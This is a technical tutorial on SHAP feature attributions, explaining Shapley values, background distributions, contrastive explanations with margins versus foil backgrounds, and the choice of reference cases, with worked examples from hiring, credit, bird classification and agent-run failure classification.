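# Contrastive and class-targeted explanations in feature attribution

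## What a feature attribution measures

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input to a machine-learning model, showing how much each input contributed to the model's output in a single case. If a lender's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30%, the attribution might assign most of that to recently opened accounts and a little to income. People compute attributions because the models that predict best, such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are usually too complicated to read directly. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a popular attribution method based on an older idea from game theory.

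Contrastive explanation is a separate subject, with roots in philosophy and psychology. It starts from the idea that someone who asks why something happened usually has an alternative in mind. For example, a person might ask why a classifier labeled a bird a crow rather than a magpie. An attribution can concern the crow score alone or the gap between the crow and magpie scores, and it can compare the photograph with different sets of other photographs. These choices change the attribution values, so it helps to know exactly what those values measure.

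### Logits, softmax and the number to split

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. For each class it computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

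where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$.

Take a toy classifier for photographs from a garden, with three classes and two features: $b$, which is 1 if the animal has a beak and 0 if not, and $w$, the share of its coat that is white. Given a photograph of an all-black crow ($b = 1$, $w = 0$), it computes:

| Class | Logit | Value for the crow photograph | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | $-1 + 5b - 4w$ | 4 | 73% |
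| Magpie | $-2 + 5b + 4w$ | 3 | 27% |
| Squirrel | $3 - 5b$ | −2 | 0.2% |

Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 10 to all three would leave the last column as it is.

A feature attribution splits one number among the input features. A classifier produces several numbers, so the user has to choose which one to explain. This number is called the explained output and is written $f(x)$ for an input $x$. For now, $f(x)$ is the crow logit, which is 4. Splitting the probability instead gives different results.

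### The Shapley formula

The rule that SHAP uses for the split comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way for players to divide what they earn together. Suppose there are $M$ players, and any group $S$ of them, called a coalition, can earn $v(S)$. Player $j$'s share is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{M}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

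where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all players and the sum runs over every coalition without $j$, including the empty one. The bracket on the right is what $j$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction looks worse than it is. Imagine the players entering a room one at a time, with all $M!$ orders equally likely. The fraction is the chance that, when $j$ comes in, the people already there are exactly the members of $S$. So the Shapley value is a player's average contribution on entering, over all orders of entry. With three players, as Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write out in full, player 1 enters an empty room a third of the time, finds only player 2 there a sixth of the time, finds only player 3 a sixth of the time, and comes last a third of the time.

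The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total. Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share. A player who never adds anything gets zero. If two games are combined, a player's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares from each game. The first three properties seem fair. The fourth is harder to justify, but without it the Shapley value would not be the only rule that qualifies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that describes the fourth property as "mathematically convenient".

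SHAP explains a prediction by treating the features as the players and the explained output as the earnings. The value $v(S)$ then has to be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, but most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, which leaves $v(S)$ undefined.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

SHAP fills the gaps with values from other cases. The set of cases that supplies them is the background distribution, often a sample of the training data. To compute $v(S)$, Kernel SHAP (the version of the method that works on any model) keeps the features in $S$ at their values in $x$, copies the remaining features from a background case, runs the model on the resulting composite, and averages over many background cases:

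$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\, r^{k}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here $r^k$ is the $k$-th background case and $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$. With $M$ features there are $2^M$ coalitions, and Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten features. With more features, Kernel SHAP uses a sample of coalitions.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A moving company's model outputs 1 (hire) for men who are good at lifting and 0 for everyone else. Of the applicants in the background set, half are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. The model's average output is therefore 0.5, while its output for a man who lifts well is 1.

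- Fix his sex and draw lifting ability from the background: the average output is 0.5, because half the applicants lift well.
- Fix his lifting ability and draw sex from the background: the average is 0.9, because 90% of them are men.

If sex enters first, the output stays at 0.5, and lifting then adds 0.5. If lifting enters first, it adds 0.4, and sex then adds 0.1. Averaging the two orders gives 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting. The model treats its two inputs the same way, so the gap comes entirely from the background, where most people are men.

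The procedure above draws the absent features independently of the present ones, but Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a conditional average, which draws the absent features from cases that match $x$ on the features in $S$. They introduce independence as a simplifying approximation, and it can change the answer considerably. Suppose the company switches to a model that hires every man and ignores lifting. Independent drawing attributes 0.10 to sex and zero to lifting. Conditional drawing attributes 0.05 to each, because every good lifter in this background is a man, so learning that someone lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1.

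Merrick and Taly regard that second result as a defect, because it credits a feature that the model never uses. Others find it useful, because an auditor may want to know that a harmless-looking feature is standing in for a protected one. Treating features as independent, however, produces composites that could not exist. Kumar and colleagues give the case of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the third value is replaced with one from another case, the multiplication no longer holds, so the explanation depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data. Other researchers have exploited this by building models that discriminate on real cases but not on the composites, so that Kernel SHAP makes them look fair. The independent version is still easier to interpret for someone who wants to know what a model's score depended on, because a feature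 that the model doesn't use always gets zero.

### The sum rule and the linear case

In any single order of entry, the contributions add up to the difference between the output with every feature present and the output with none. The average over orders must add up to the same difference. With every feature present the output is $f(x)$. With none present, every value comes from the background, and the result is the average of $f$ over the background, which is the base value. Hence the sum rule:

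$$\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_j = f(x) - \mathrm{E}[f(X)]$$

where $X$ is a random background case. In the first hiring example, 0.05 and 0.45 add up to 1 minus 0.5. Aas and colleagues illustrate the rule with a model that predicts the chance that a given driver will crash. The SHAP values for that driver add up to the gap between his predicted chance and the average over everybody with a licence. They do not add up to his predicted chance, and a driver whose risk is high but typical has values that sum to nothing.

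For a linear model the whole apparatus collapses into one line. Let $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, and draw absent features independently of the present ones. Then

$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j\in S}\beta_j x_j + \sum_{j\notin S}\beta_j\,\mathrm{E}[X_j]$$

When feature $i$ joins the coalition, only its own term changes, from $\beta_i\,\mathrm{E}[X_i]$ to $\beta_i x_i$. The change is the same whichever features are already present, so averaging over orders has no effect, and

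$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[X_i])$$

That is the weight times the distance between the feature's value and its background mean. The base value is $\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j\,\mathrm{E}[X_j]$. (Readers who go back to Lundberg and Lee will find the base value of a linear model given as the constant term alone. In general the values then fail to add up; the form that Aas and colleagues give is the right one.)

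In the garden example, suppose that 60% of the background photographs show an animal with a beak and that the average coat is 25% white. The base value of the crow logit is $-1 + 5(0.6) - 4(0.25) = 1$. The crow's beak gets $5 \times (1 - 0.6) = 2$. Its lack of white gets $-4 \times (0 - 0.25) = 1$, which is positive because white lowers the crow logit and this bird has less white than average. The two values add up to 3, the difference between the base value of 1 and this bird's logit of 4.

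Linear models make the method look somewhat better than it is. Kumar and colleagues also work through a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and each averages zero. The method gives every feature an equal share of the output, even if one has a far larger value than the rest.

### Why P rather than Q?

So far, "contributed" has had a purely arithmetical meaning. Philosophers have thought harder about when a contribution explains something. Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, starts from the view that to explain an event is to give information about its causes. But every event has many causes, and not all of them explain it. As Lipton points out in *Making a Difference*, the oxygen and the spark both caused the fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Which cause explains an event also depends on who is asking. A farmer blames a famine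 in India on the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to store food. Lipton argues that they are answering different questions. The drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of stored food may explain why the famine happened in India rather than in another country.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought this work to computer scientists, drawing on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. Miller's first finding is that people who ask why P happened nearly always mean "why P rather than Q?". Following Lipton, he calls P the fact and Q, the alternative that did not happen, the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, but a good answer for one foil can be useless for another. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth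 opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot was a reason to do either.

Under Lipton's difference condition, a good explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q not happening. In his standard example, Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he, rather than Jones, developed paresis (a form of partial paralysis), if Jones never had syphilis. If Doe also had syphilis but stayed well, Smith's infection cannot explain why Smith rather than Doe fell ill, even though it caused Smith's illness.

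Lipton admits that he has no general account of what makes one event the counterpart of another, or of what to say when several differences favor opposite outcomes, and that his condition works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare. A classifier given one photograph provides only one case, so the natural adaptation is to look for a feature that supports the class the model chose and does not equally support the foil. Having a beak explains why a classifier called an animal a bird, but not why it chose "crow" rather than "magpie", because magpies also have beaks. The absence of white feathers explains that choice.

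Philosophers still disagree about whether all explanation is contrastive. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes three views: that every scientific explanation is contrastive, that none really is, and that the dispute is only verbal. The dispute matters little here, because someone who asks why a model predicted crow rather than magpie has named magpie as the foil, and an answer that ignores the foil doesn't address their question.

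An ordinary SHAP plot can mislead readers about why the model chose crow over magpie. For the crow photograph, it shows two bars, beak at +2 and lack of white at +1. The beak has the larger bar, but it adds 5 to both the crow and magpie logits, so by Lipton's condition it explains nothing about that choice. The plot can't show this because its calculation uses only the crow logit and the background photographs, and changing the magpie formula would leave both bars the same. (Splitting the crow probability would bring magpie in through the denominator of softmax, but mixed together with squirrel.) A class-targeted attribution, which splits a single class's score, does involve a kind of contrast. Kumar and colleagues describe SHAP values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?". The foil in that question is the average crow score, which in the garden is 1. A contrastive attribution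 with magpie as the foil would also need the magpie score.

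## Two places where a comparison enters: the output and the reference

A user who wants to compare a class with a foil, such as magpies, can introduce the foil in two places. They can change the explained output from one class's score to the gap between that score and the magpie score. Or they can change the reference cases, since SHAP measures every feature against a background, which the user can fill with magpies. People call both results contrastive explanations, but they address different questions and give different numbers.

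### A classifier for agent runs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system as it goes. One attempt at a task is a run. Suppose a developer wants to sort runs into three classes: success, tool error (a call to a tool went wrong and the agent never recovered) and state loss (the agent lost track of what it had already done). The developer trains a linear classifier on three features:

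- $n$, the length of the run in tens of steps;
- $e$, which is 1 if a tool returned an error and 0 if not;
- $c$, which is 1 if the run overflowed the context, the limited amount of text that the language model can take in at once.

The run to explain took 30 steps, hit a tool error and stayed within the context, so $n = 3$, $e = 1$ and $c = 0$.

| Class | Logit | Value for this run | Probability |
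|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | $n + 2e$ | 5 | 87.6% |
| State loss | $n + 2c$ | 3 | 11.8% |
| Success | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |

The numbers are invented, but the setup resembles a real study. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a language model to flag violations in the logs of agent runs, such as incorrect tool use or inconsistent tracking of state, and then related the flags to whether each run succeeded. The toy classifier has two failure classes because its developer has a narrower question. The developer wants to know why it predicted tool error rather than state loss for this run, even though the run was long and long runs often end in state loss.

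There are two candidate backgrounds, all runs and state-loss runs only. For a linear model, the means are all that matters:

| | $n$ | $e$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| This run | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean over all runs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean over state-loss runs | 3 | 0 | 1 |

### Four attributions of the same run

There are also two candidate outputs. One is the tool-error logit, $n + 2e$. The other is the margin of tool error over state loss:

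$$(n + 2e) - (n + 2c) = 2e - 2c$$

For this run the margin is 2, so tool error is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as state loss (here $e$ is the constant 2.718, not the error flag). The success class doesn't affect this ratio. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of logit difference to study language models' mistakes, partly because subtracting one logit from the other removes the computation they share.

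Each SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the background mean. With two outputs and two backgrounds there are four sets of values, written here in the order $(n, e, c)$:

| Explained output | Against all runs | Against state-loss runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-error logit | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Margin of tool error over state loss | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 2) |

In the top left cell, for example, run length gets $1 \times (3 - 1) = 2$, the tool-error flag gets $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$, and the overflow flag gets zero because its weight in the tool-error logit is zero. In the bottom right cell, run length gets zero because its weight is zero, the tool-error flag gets $2 \times (1 - 0) = 2$, and the overflow flag gets $-2 \times (0 - 1) = 2$. The last value is positive because overflow counts against tool error in the margin, and this run had no overflow.

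By the sum rule, each set of values must add up to the explained output minus its base value, and that difference gives the question in words:

| Output and background | This run | Base value | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-error logit, all runs | 5 | 2 | 3 | Why is the tool-error score higher for this run than for the average run? |
| Tool-error logit, state-loss runs | 5 | 3 | 2 | Why is the tool-error score higher for this run than for the average state-loss run? |
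| Margin, all runs | 2 | 0 | 2 | Why does the model favor tool error over state loss here, when on average it favors neither? |
| Margin, state-loss runs | 2 | −2 | 4 | Why does the model favor tool error over state loss here, when in state-loss runs it favors state loss? |

Two of the sums are both 2 by coincidence. One is the difference between two tool-error scores and the other is the difference between two margins, and they are distributed differently across the features.

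Philosophers have a name for each kind of contrast. Miller's 2018 paper, which has the same main title as Lipton's, *Contrastive Explanation*, describes them using Van Bouwel and Weber's classification. A P-contrast asks why an object has property P rather than property Q. An O-contrast asks why one object has P while another has Q. The foil of a P-contrast did not happen, but the foil of an O-contrast did, to a different object. Taking the margin gives a P-contrast, since both logits belong to the same run and the model did not classify that run as state loss. Filling the background with state-loss runs gives an O-contrast, because those runs exist. Doing both gives the bottom right cell.

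The two comparisons are easy to confuse because they can give the same answer, as they do in Miller's example of a hypothetical program that identifies arthropods from a table of their features. In the table, bees and flies both have six legs, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. Leg count is irrelevant to "why bee rather than fly?" on either reading of the question, because the same table describes both the animals and the program's rules. In a trained classifier, the features of the cases and how the model weighs them are separate matters.

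### What each comparison cancels

In the ordinary explanation, in the top left cell, run length contributes 2 of the 3 points. It adds exactly as much to the state-loss logit, so it helps explain why the model expects a failure rather than a success, but not why it chose tool error over state loss. A developer who reads only the ordinary explanation will probably miss this and conclude that the model chose tool error because the run was long.

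The remaining three cells all give run length zero, for reasons that differ from cell to cell. If $\beta_i^P$ is the weight of feature $i$ in the fact's logit and $\beta_i^Q$ its weight in the foil's, the value of the feature in a margin attribution is

$$\phi_i = (\beta_i^P - \beta_i^Q)\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[X_i])$$

A margin cancels a feature when both classes give it the same weight, which makes the left bracket zero. A foil background does so when the feature's value in this run equals its average over the foil runs, which makes the right bracket zero. In the example, run length happens to meet both conditions, because its weight is 1 in both logits and this run is exactly as long as the average state-loss run.

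Changing one number at a time pulls the two apart. First let the state-loss runs average 20 steps instead of 30, so that their mean $n$ is 2, and leave everything else alone. Then restore that mean and instead raise the weight of run length in the state-loss logit from 1 to 1.5. The value of run length in the four cells becomes:

| | Logit, all runs | Logit, state-loss runs | Margin, all runs | Margin, state-loss runs |
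|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State-loss mean of $n$ is 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State-loss weight of $n$ is 1.5 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With the shorter state-loss runs, the foil background no longer removes run length from the tool-error logit, and the full set of values is (1, 2, 0). The margin still removes it because the margin formula hasn't changed. With the new weight, length favors state loss over tool error, and the margin against all runs gives it a value of −1. The foil background hides this effect because this run isn't longer than the runs it is compared with.

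Whether a feature is removed therefore depends on the data when the comparison uses a foil background, and on the model when it uses a margin. Readers can easily mistake a zero against a foil background for a sign that the model ignores the feature. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example in which two equivalent models assign a man's sex a value of 0 or −10. Because the reference case is all zeros, the value depends only on whether the data code "male" as 0 or as 1.

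Sometimes the user wants this cancellation. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, found that sex no longer contributed to a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of death when they compared him only with older men. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, suggest choosing a reference that matches a person on features they cannot change, such as age, so that the credit goes to the features they can change.

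The ordinary explanation already includes the comparison with state-loss runs, but averages it with comparisons to the other runs. Merrick and Taly prove that SHAP values computed against a group of references equal the average of the values computed against each reference alone. The 2 points for run length are therefore an average over all runs, and that average hides the difference between the state-loss runs, which contribute 0, and the other runs, which are shorter and contribute more than 2.

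### What a foil background misses

The top right cell, (0, 2, 0), partly answers the developer's question by dropping run length and crediting the tool error, but it leaves out the fact that the run never overflowed its context. If it had, the state-loss logit would have been 5 instead of 3, and the model would have rated the two failures equally likely.

Changing the background again will not help, because the tool-error logit does not depend on the overflow flag. When features are drawn independently, the flag gets zero attribution against any background. In terms of Lipton's difference condition, the tool error is the cause of the fact and the missing overflow is the absence on the foil's side, but attributing the tool-error logit can identify only the cause.

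Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* that the contrastive question should determine the background of reference cases. This is sound advice, but when there are three or more classes, the question should also determine which output is explained. A yes-or-no model doesn't have this problem because it has only one score, and the log-odds of that score (the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no) is already the margin of yes over no. This may be why discussions of contrast that start from loan decisions focus on the reference cases.

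All four cells describe the classifier, not the agent. If long runs are the ones that overflow, length may well affect, through $c$, how an agent fails. An attribution of the classifier's margin assigns all of that effect to $c$, because $c$ is the feature in the formula.

### Subtracting one class from another

Nobody has to run SHAP separately for every pair of classes. The attribution of a margin equals the difference between the attributions of the two logits:

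$$\phi_i(z_P - z_Q;\, B) = \phi_i(z_P;\, B) - \phi_i(z_Q;\, B)$$

where $z_P$ and $z_Q$ are the logits of the fact and the foil and $B$ is the background. The rule holds for every model, linear or not. Each composite yields both logits at once, so a coalition's value for the margin is its value for one logit minus its value for the other. The fourth Shapley property, the one about combined games, carries that subtraction over to the features' shares. This saves a lot of work: attributions of 1,000 class logits contain the attributions of all 499,500 pairs.

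To check it on the example, attribute the state-loss logit, $n + 2c$, against all runs. Run length gets 2, the tool-error flag 0 and the overflow flag $2 \times (0 - 0.5) = -1$. Subtracting gives

$$(2, 1, 0) - (2, 0, -1) = (0, 1, 1)$$

which is the bottom left cell. Against state-loss runs the state-loss logit gets (0, 0, −2), and (0, 2, 0) minus that is (0, 2, 2), the bottom right cell.

Both attributions have to be on the same logit scale. If the two scores came from separate models, and the tool-error logit were halved in one of them, the tool-error attributions against all runs would be (1, 0.5, 0). The subtraction would then give (−1, 0.5, 1), and run length would appear to favor state loss when it favors neither. Subtracting probability attributions correctly attributes the gap between the two probabilities, but that gap also depends on the success class, so it is not the margin.

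Subtracting the same term from every logit can change the explanation of a single logit, but not that of a margin. If we subtract $n$ from all three logits, success becomes $-n$, tool error $2e$ and state loss $2c$. Every probability stays the same for every possible run, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. The margin between tool error and state loss is still $2e - 2c$. But the tool-error logit now gets (0, 1, 0) against all runs, so the feature that led the ordinary explanation gets zero. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) removes this arbitrary common level by centering the logits, that is, by subtracting their average from each. The centered tool-error logit gets (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) against all runs in either version of the model. Centering doesn't change margins, provided that both logits are centered or neither is.

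Software can also break the rule. Hentschel notes that Kernel SHAP by default fits a separate sparse regression for each output. Sparse regression sets many small values to zero, and it may zero out different features for different classes, in which case the class attributions no longer combine correctly. The rule holds again when the sparse setting is switched off.

### When each class has its own background

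The subtraction rule also requires a common background. This is the condition people are most likely to violate, because comparing each class's score with a group chosen for that class sounds reasonable. Suppose the developer attributes the tool-error logit against all runs, which gives (2, 1, 0), and the state-loss logit against state-loss runs, which gives (0, 0, −2). Subtracting gives (2, 1, 2), so run length ties for the largest attribution even though it does not appear in the margin.

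If the backgrounds are swapped, the attributions are (0, 2, 0) for the tool-error logit against state-loss runs and (2, 0, −1) for the state-loss logit against all runs. Subtracting the second from the first gives (−2, 2, 1). The swap therefore changes run length from counting strongly for tool error to counting strongly against it, although its correct attribution is zero in both cases.

The algebra shows where the false values come from. If the fact's logit has background means $\mu_i^P$ and the foil's has $\mu_i^Q$, subtracting the two attributions gives

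$$(\beta_i^P - \beta_i^Q)(x_i - \mu_i^P) + \beta_i^Q(\mu_i^Q - \mu_i^P)$$

The left-hand term is the correct value against the fact's background. The right-hand term is the foil's weight times the difference between the two backgrounds. It does not contain $x_i$, so it would be the same for every run the developer might try to explain. Hentschel explains in game-theoretic terms that separate backgrounds define different games, so their results need not be consistent with one another.

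The sum rule gives some protection against such mixing. The mixed values (2, 1, 2) add up to 5, and (−2, 2, 1) add up to 1. This run's margin is 2 above the average for all runs and 4 above the average for state-loss runs, so neither sum matches either difference.

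## Choosing the reference cases

Sharing a background keeps the attributions of different classes consistent, but the choice of background still greatly affects them. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, explain the function $-2x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 0.5x_3$ at the point (1, 1, 1). The three features get attributions of −2, 1.5 and 0.5 against a single reference of zeros, but all three get zero against a set of points centered on (1, 1, 1). Herren and colleagues conclude that there is no mathematical way to settle which Shapley values to use, because the reference is part of the definition of what SHAP estimates.

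The choice has to come from the question instead. There are six main options:

| Reference cases | Question |
|---|---|
| All the data | Why does this case differ from the average case? |
| A single baseline | Why does it differ from this particular input? |
| Cases with another outcome | Why did it not turn out like those? |
| Matched cases | Why does it differ from other cases of its kind? |
| Counterfactuals | Why does it differ from similar inputs that get another output? |
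| Cases near a neutral prediction | Why does it differ from cases on which the model takes no strong view? |

### All the data

Most people use the whole training set, or a random sample of it, as the reference cases. The base value is then the model's average output, and nobody has to justify choosing a particular subgroup. But the person asking for the explanation often has a different comparison in mind, and a large mixed group can hide opposite effects.

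The moving company's model, which hires only men who are good at lifting, shows how the mixture works. The 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting are averages over three comparisons:

| Reference applicant | Share | Sex | Lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who lifts well | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Man who does not | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Woman who does not | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Half of the applicants contribute nothing, because they match him on both features. Most of the others are men, who differ from him only in lifting. Sex matters only in the comparison with women, which has a weight of 10%. Merrick and Taly found that several published Shapley methods disagree about this applicant only because they weight the comparisons differently. One method weights all four combinations of sex and lifting equally and gives each feature 0.375. Another draws each absent feature separately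 from its own column of the data and gives 0.075 to sex and 0.475 to lifting.

Real data can produce worse distortions. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bike rentals and explained a prediction of 210. When they compared it with the whole dataset, temperature got an attribution of 47 and the hour of the day got 3. Yet the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with a single reference. Its attributions were often large, but some were positive and others negative, presumably because some references came from quieter hours and others from busier ones. They nearly canceled out when averaged, which made the hour look unimportant.

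Their remedy is to compute the attributions against each reference separately and then sort the references into clusters that give similar attributions. They tried this on a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The person they explained was well educated but had a surprisingly low score, about 0.06. Three of the five features are enough to show the pattern:

| References | Average prediction | Education | Marital status | Capital gains |
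|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Cluster of 55% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Cluster of 28% | 0.31 | 0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Cluster of 10% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Cluster of 4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.70 |
| Cluster of 2% | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.14 | 0.01 |

Education raises this person's score relative to 28% of the references and lowers it, sometimes by a lot, relative to several smaller groups, although it looks irrelevant in the top row. The model scores more than half of the references about as low as this person, which pulls every average toward zero. The clusters are unlabeled, so the analyst still has to work out who is in them.

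Large backgrounds are also expensive, because Kernel SHAP runs the model once for every pairing of a coalition with a reference. The standard software warns users who supply more than 100 references, and many people stop there. With 100 random references, the bike model's hour feature got −10 and its working-day feature got 8. To judge such numbers, Merrick and Taly use the ordinary confidence interval for a mean:

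$$\bar\phi \pm \frac{1.96 \times s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average attribution over $N$ references and $s$ is the standard deviation of the single-reference values. The 95% intervals were −36 to 15 for the hour and −1 to 12 for the working day, so neither number even had a reliable sign. The first interval implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals, which is huge beside a prediction of 210. With the full test set the intervals shrank to 0.0 to 5.1 and 0.6 to 2.0. Halving an interval takes four times as many references. A second version of the formula also covers random variation from the SHAP estimator. Neither version can show whether the references suit the question.

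### A single baseline

A single reference takes little computation and works well when everyone agrees on an input that stands for "nothing". *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that adds up four inputs. At (1, 2, 3, 4), a reference of zeros gives the features attributions of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are their own values. With 100 random references between 0 and 10, the same features get −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Both answers are correct, but the first looks better because zero means "absent" in a sum. Geada and colleagues point out that the user must already understand the model to know this.

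Black is a common baseline for images, but it biases the result against dark pixels. Chen and colleagues explained a classifier of small photographs against an all-black image and found that dark pixels got very little credit, even where they seemed to matter to the picture. A pixel that is already black doesn't change when the baseline replaces it. When they used 1,000 random training images as baselines instead, the dark pixels got a much larger share of the credit.

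If the reference case is the average input, the model's output for it can differ from the model's average output. Hentschel illustrates this with the function $f(x) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where both features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The average output is 2, but the output at the average input, (0, 0), is 1. Attributions against the average input therefore add up to the prediction's difference from 1, although the user probably wanted its difference from the average prediction. An average input can also describe someone who could not exist, such as a loan applicant who is 60% married.

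### Cases with another outcome

When someone expected a different outcome, it is natural to compare the case with others that had the expected outcome. In Merrick and Taly's example, grading software gives an essay a B+. The student presumably wants to know why it was not an A−, so the references should be the A− essays rather than every essay in the pool.

They tested the idea on a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. It gave one high-income applicant a score of 0.28, and they assumed a cutoff that accepts the safest 15% of applications, so the model rejected this one. They computed the attributions against all applications and then against the accepted ones only:

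| | All applications | Accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The gap to explain grows from 0.14 in the first column to 0.23 in the second. Most of the increase is attributed to three features that seemed to play no part in the first column. Because 85% of applications were rejected, the first column mostly compares a rejected applicant with other rejected applicants. The confidence intervals were no wider than ±0.0007, so the random choice of references can't explain the difference. Still, recently opened accounts contribute the most in both columns, so an applicant who asked only for the main reason would get the same answer from either.

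The right comparison group is less obvious when the prediction was wrong. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Explain Without Context*, looked at a borrower who defaulted although a credit model had given a score close to the median. They used three reference groups:

- Against all applicants, monthly income was the most important feature.
- Against applicants who repaid, monthly income was again the most important. Most applicants in the data repaid, so this group and the first were nearly the same.
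- Against defaulters, income mattered less, and two other features came forward: the number of payments more than 90 days late and the share of available credit in use. The second of these also changed sign.

Woźnica and colleagues recommend using the defaulters as the reference cases, because the bank wants to know why the model failed to recognize this borrower as one of them. The same reasoning supports comparing other failures that a model missed with cases that did fail.

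Reference cases with "another outcome" can be chosen by what the model predicted, as with the accepted applications, or by what happened, as with the defaulters. Predictions are the better criterion for explaining why the model decided as it did, because a group defined by events includes cases the model got wrong. To explain why the model missed something, an analyst has to define the group by events. The analyst can also narrow the group to the defaulters the model caught, to see what they had that this borrower lacked.

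### Matched cases

A group with another outcome may differ from the case being explained in ways that are irrelevant to the question. Matching removes those differences by restricting the background to cases that share certain features with that case. Chen and colleagues, for example, compared a 74-year-old man only with older men. This removed the effect of sex and made his physical activity much more important, because he was active for his age but not for the population as a whole.

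Chen and colleagues suggest forming such groups automatically, by clustering people on features such as age and sex. To check the results, they hid features in order of attribution and measured the effect on the predictions. Attributions against the matched group did much better than those against everybody. But the test replaced each hidden feature with its average among older men, which favors attributions computed against that same group. The test therefore confirms that the matched attributions explain a prediction relative to older men, but it can't show that this is the better comparison to make.

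The right breadth for the reference group depends on what the user wants to do. Woźnica and colleagues explain a model's estimate of the market value of Yuriy Lodygin, a goalkeeper with a reflex rating of 82. When he is compared with all footballers, his reflexes raise the estimate more than any other feature, as they would for almost any goalkeeper. When he is compared with other goalkeepers, his reflexes raise it by less, and when he is compared with the most valuable goalkeepers, they lower it. Only the last comparison is much use to a goalkeeper who wants to know what to improve.

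Reference cases that match the input too closely can leave nothing to explain. A linear function's average output over the cloud of points around (1, 1, 1) equals its output at that point, so there is no difference to attribute. A sensible rule is to match on what the user takes for granted and never on what they are asking about. The developer with the 30-step agent run could reasonably compare it with other long runs, but matching on whether a tool had failed would hide the feature they are looking for.

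### Counterfactuals

In this literature, a counterfactual is an input close to the original that gets a different prediction. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini and colleagues use a set of counterfactuals as the background and call the method Counterfactual SHAP. It combines the two previous ideas, since the references resemble the case but have a different outcome. A rejected applicant with new accounts and no mortgage would be compared with accepted applicants in a similar position, not with long-standing homeowners.

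They also complain that a SHAP value does not show which way to change a feature. In a linear model, for example, a positive value can come from a positive weight and a high feature value, or from a negative weight and a low one. Counterfactual SHAP therefore adds an arrow to each feature, which they call the derived trend:

$$\tau_i = \mathrm{sgn}\bigl(\mathrm{E}[x'_i] - x_i\bigr)$$

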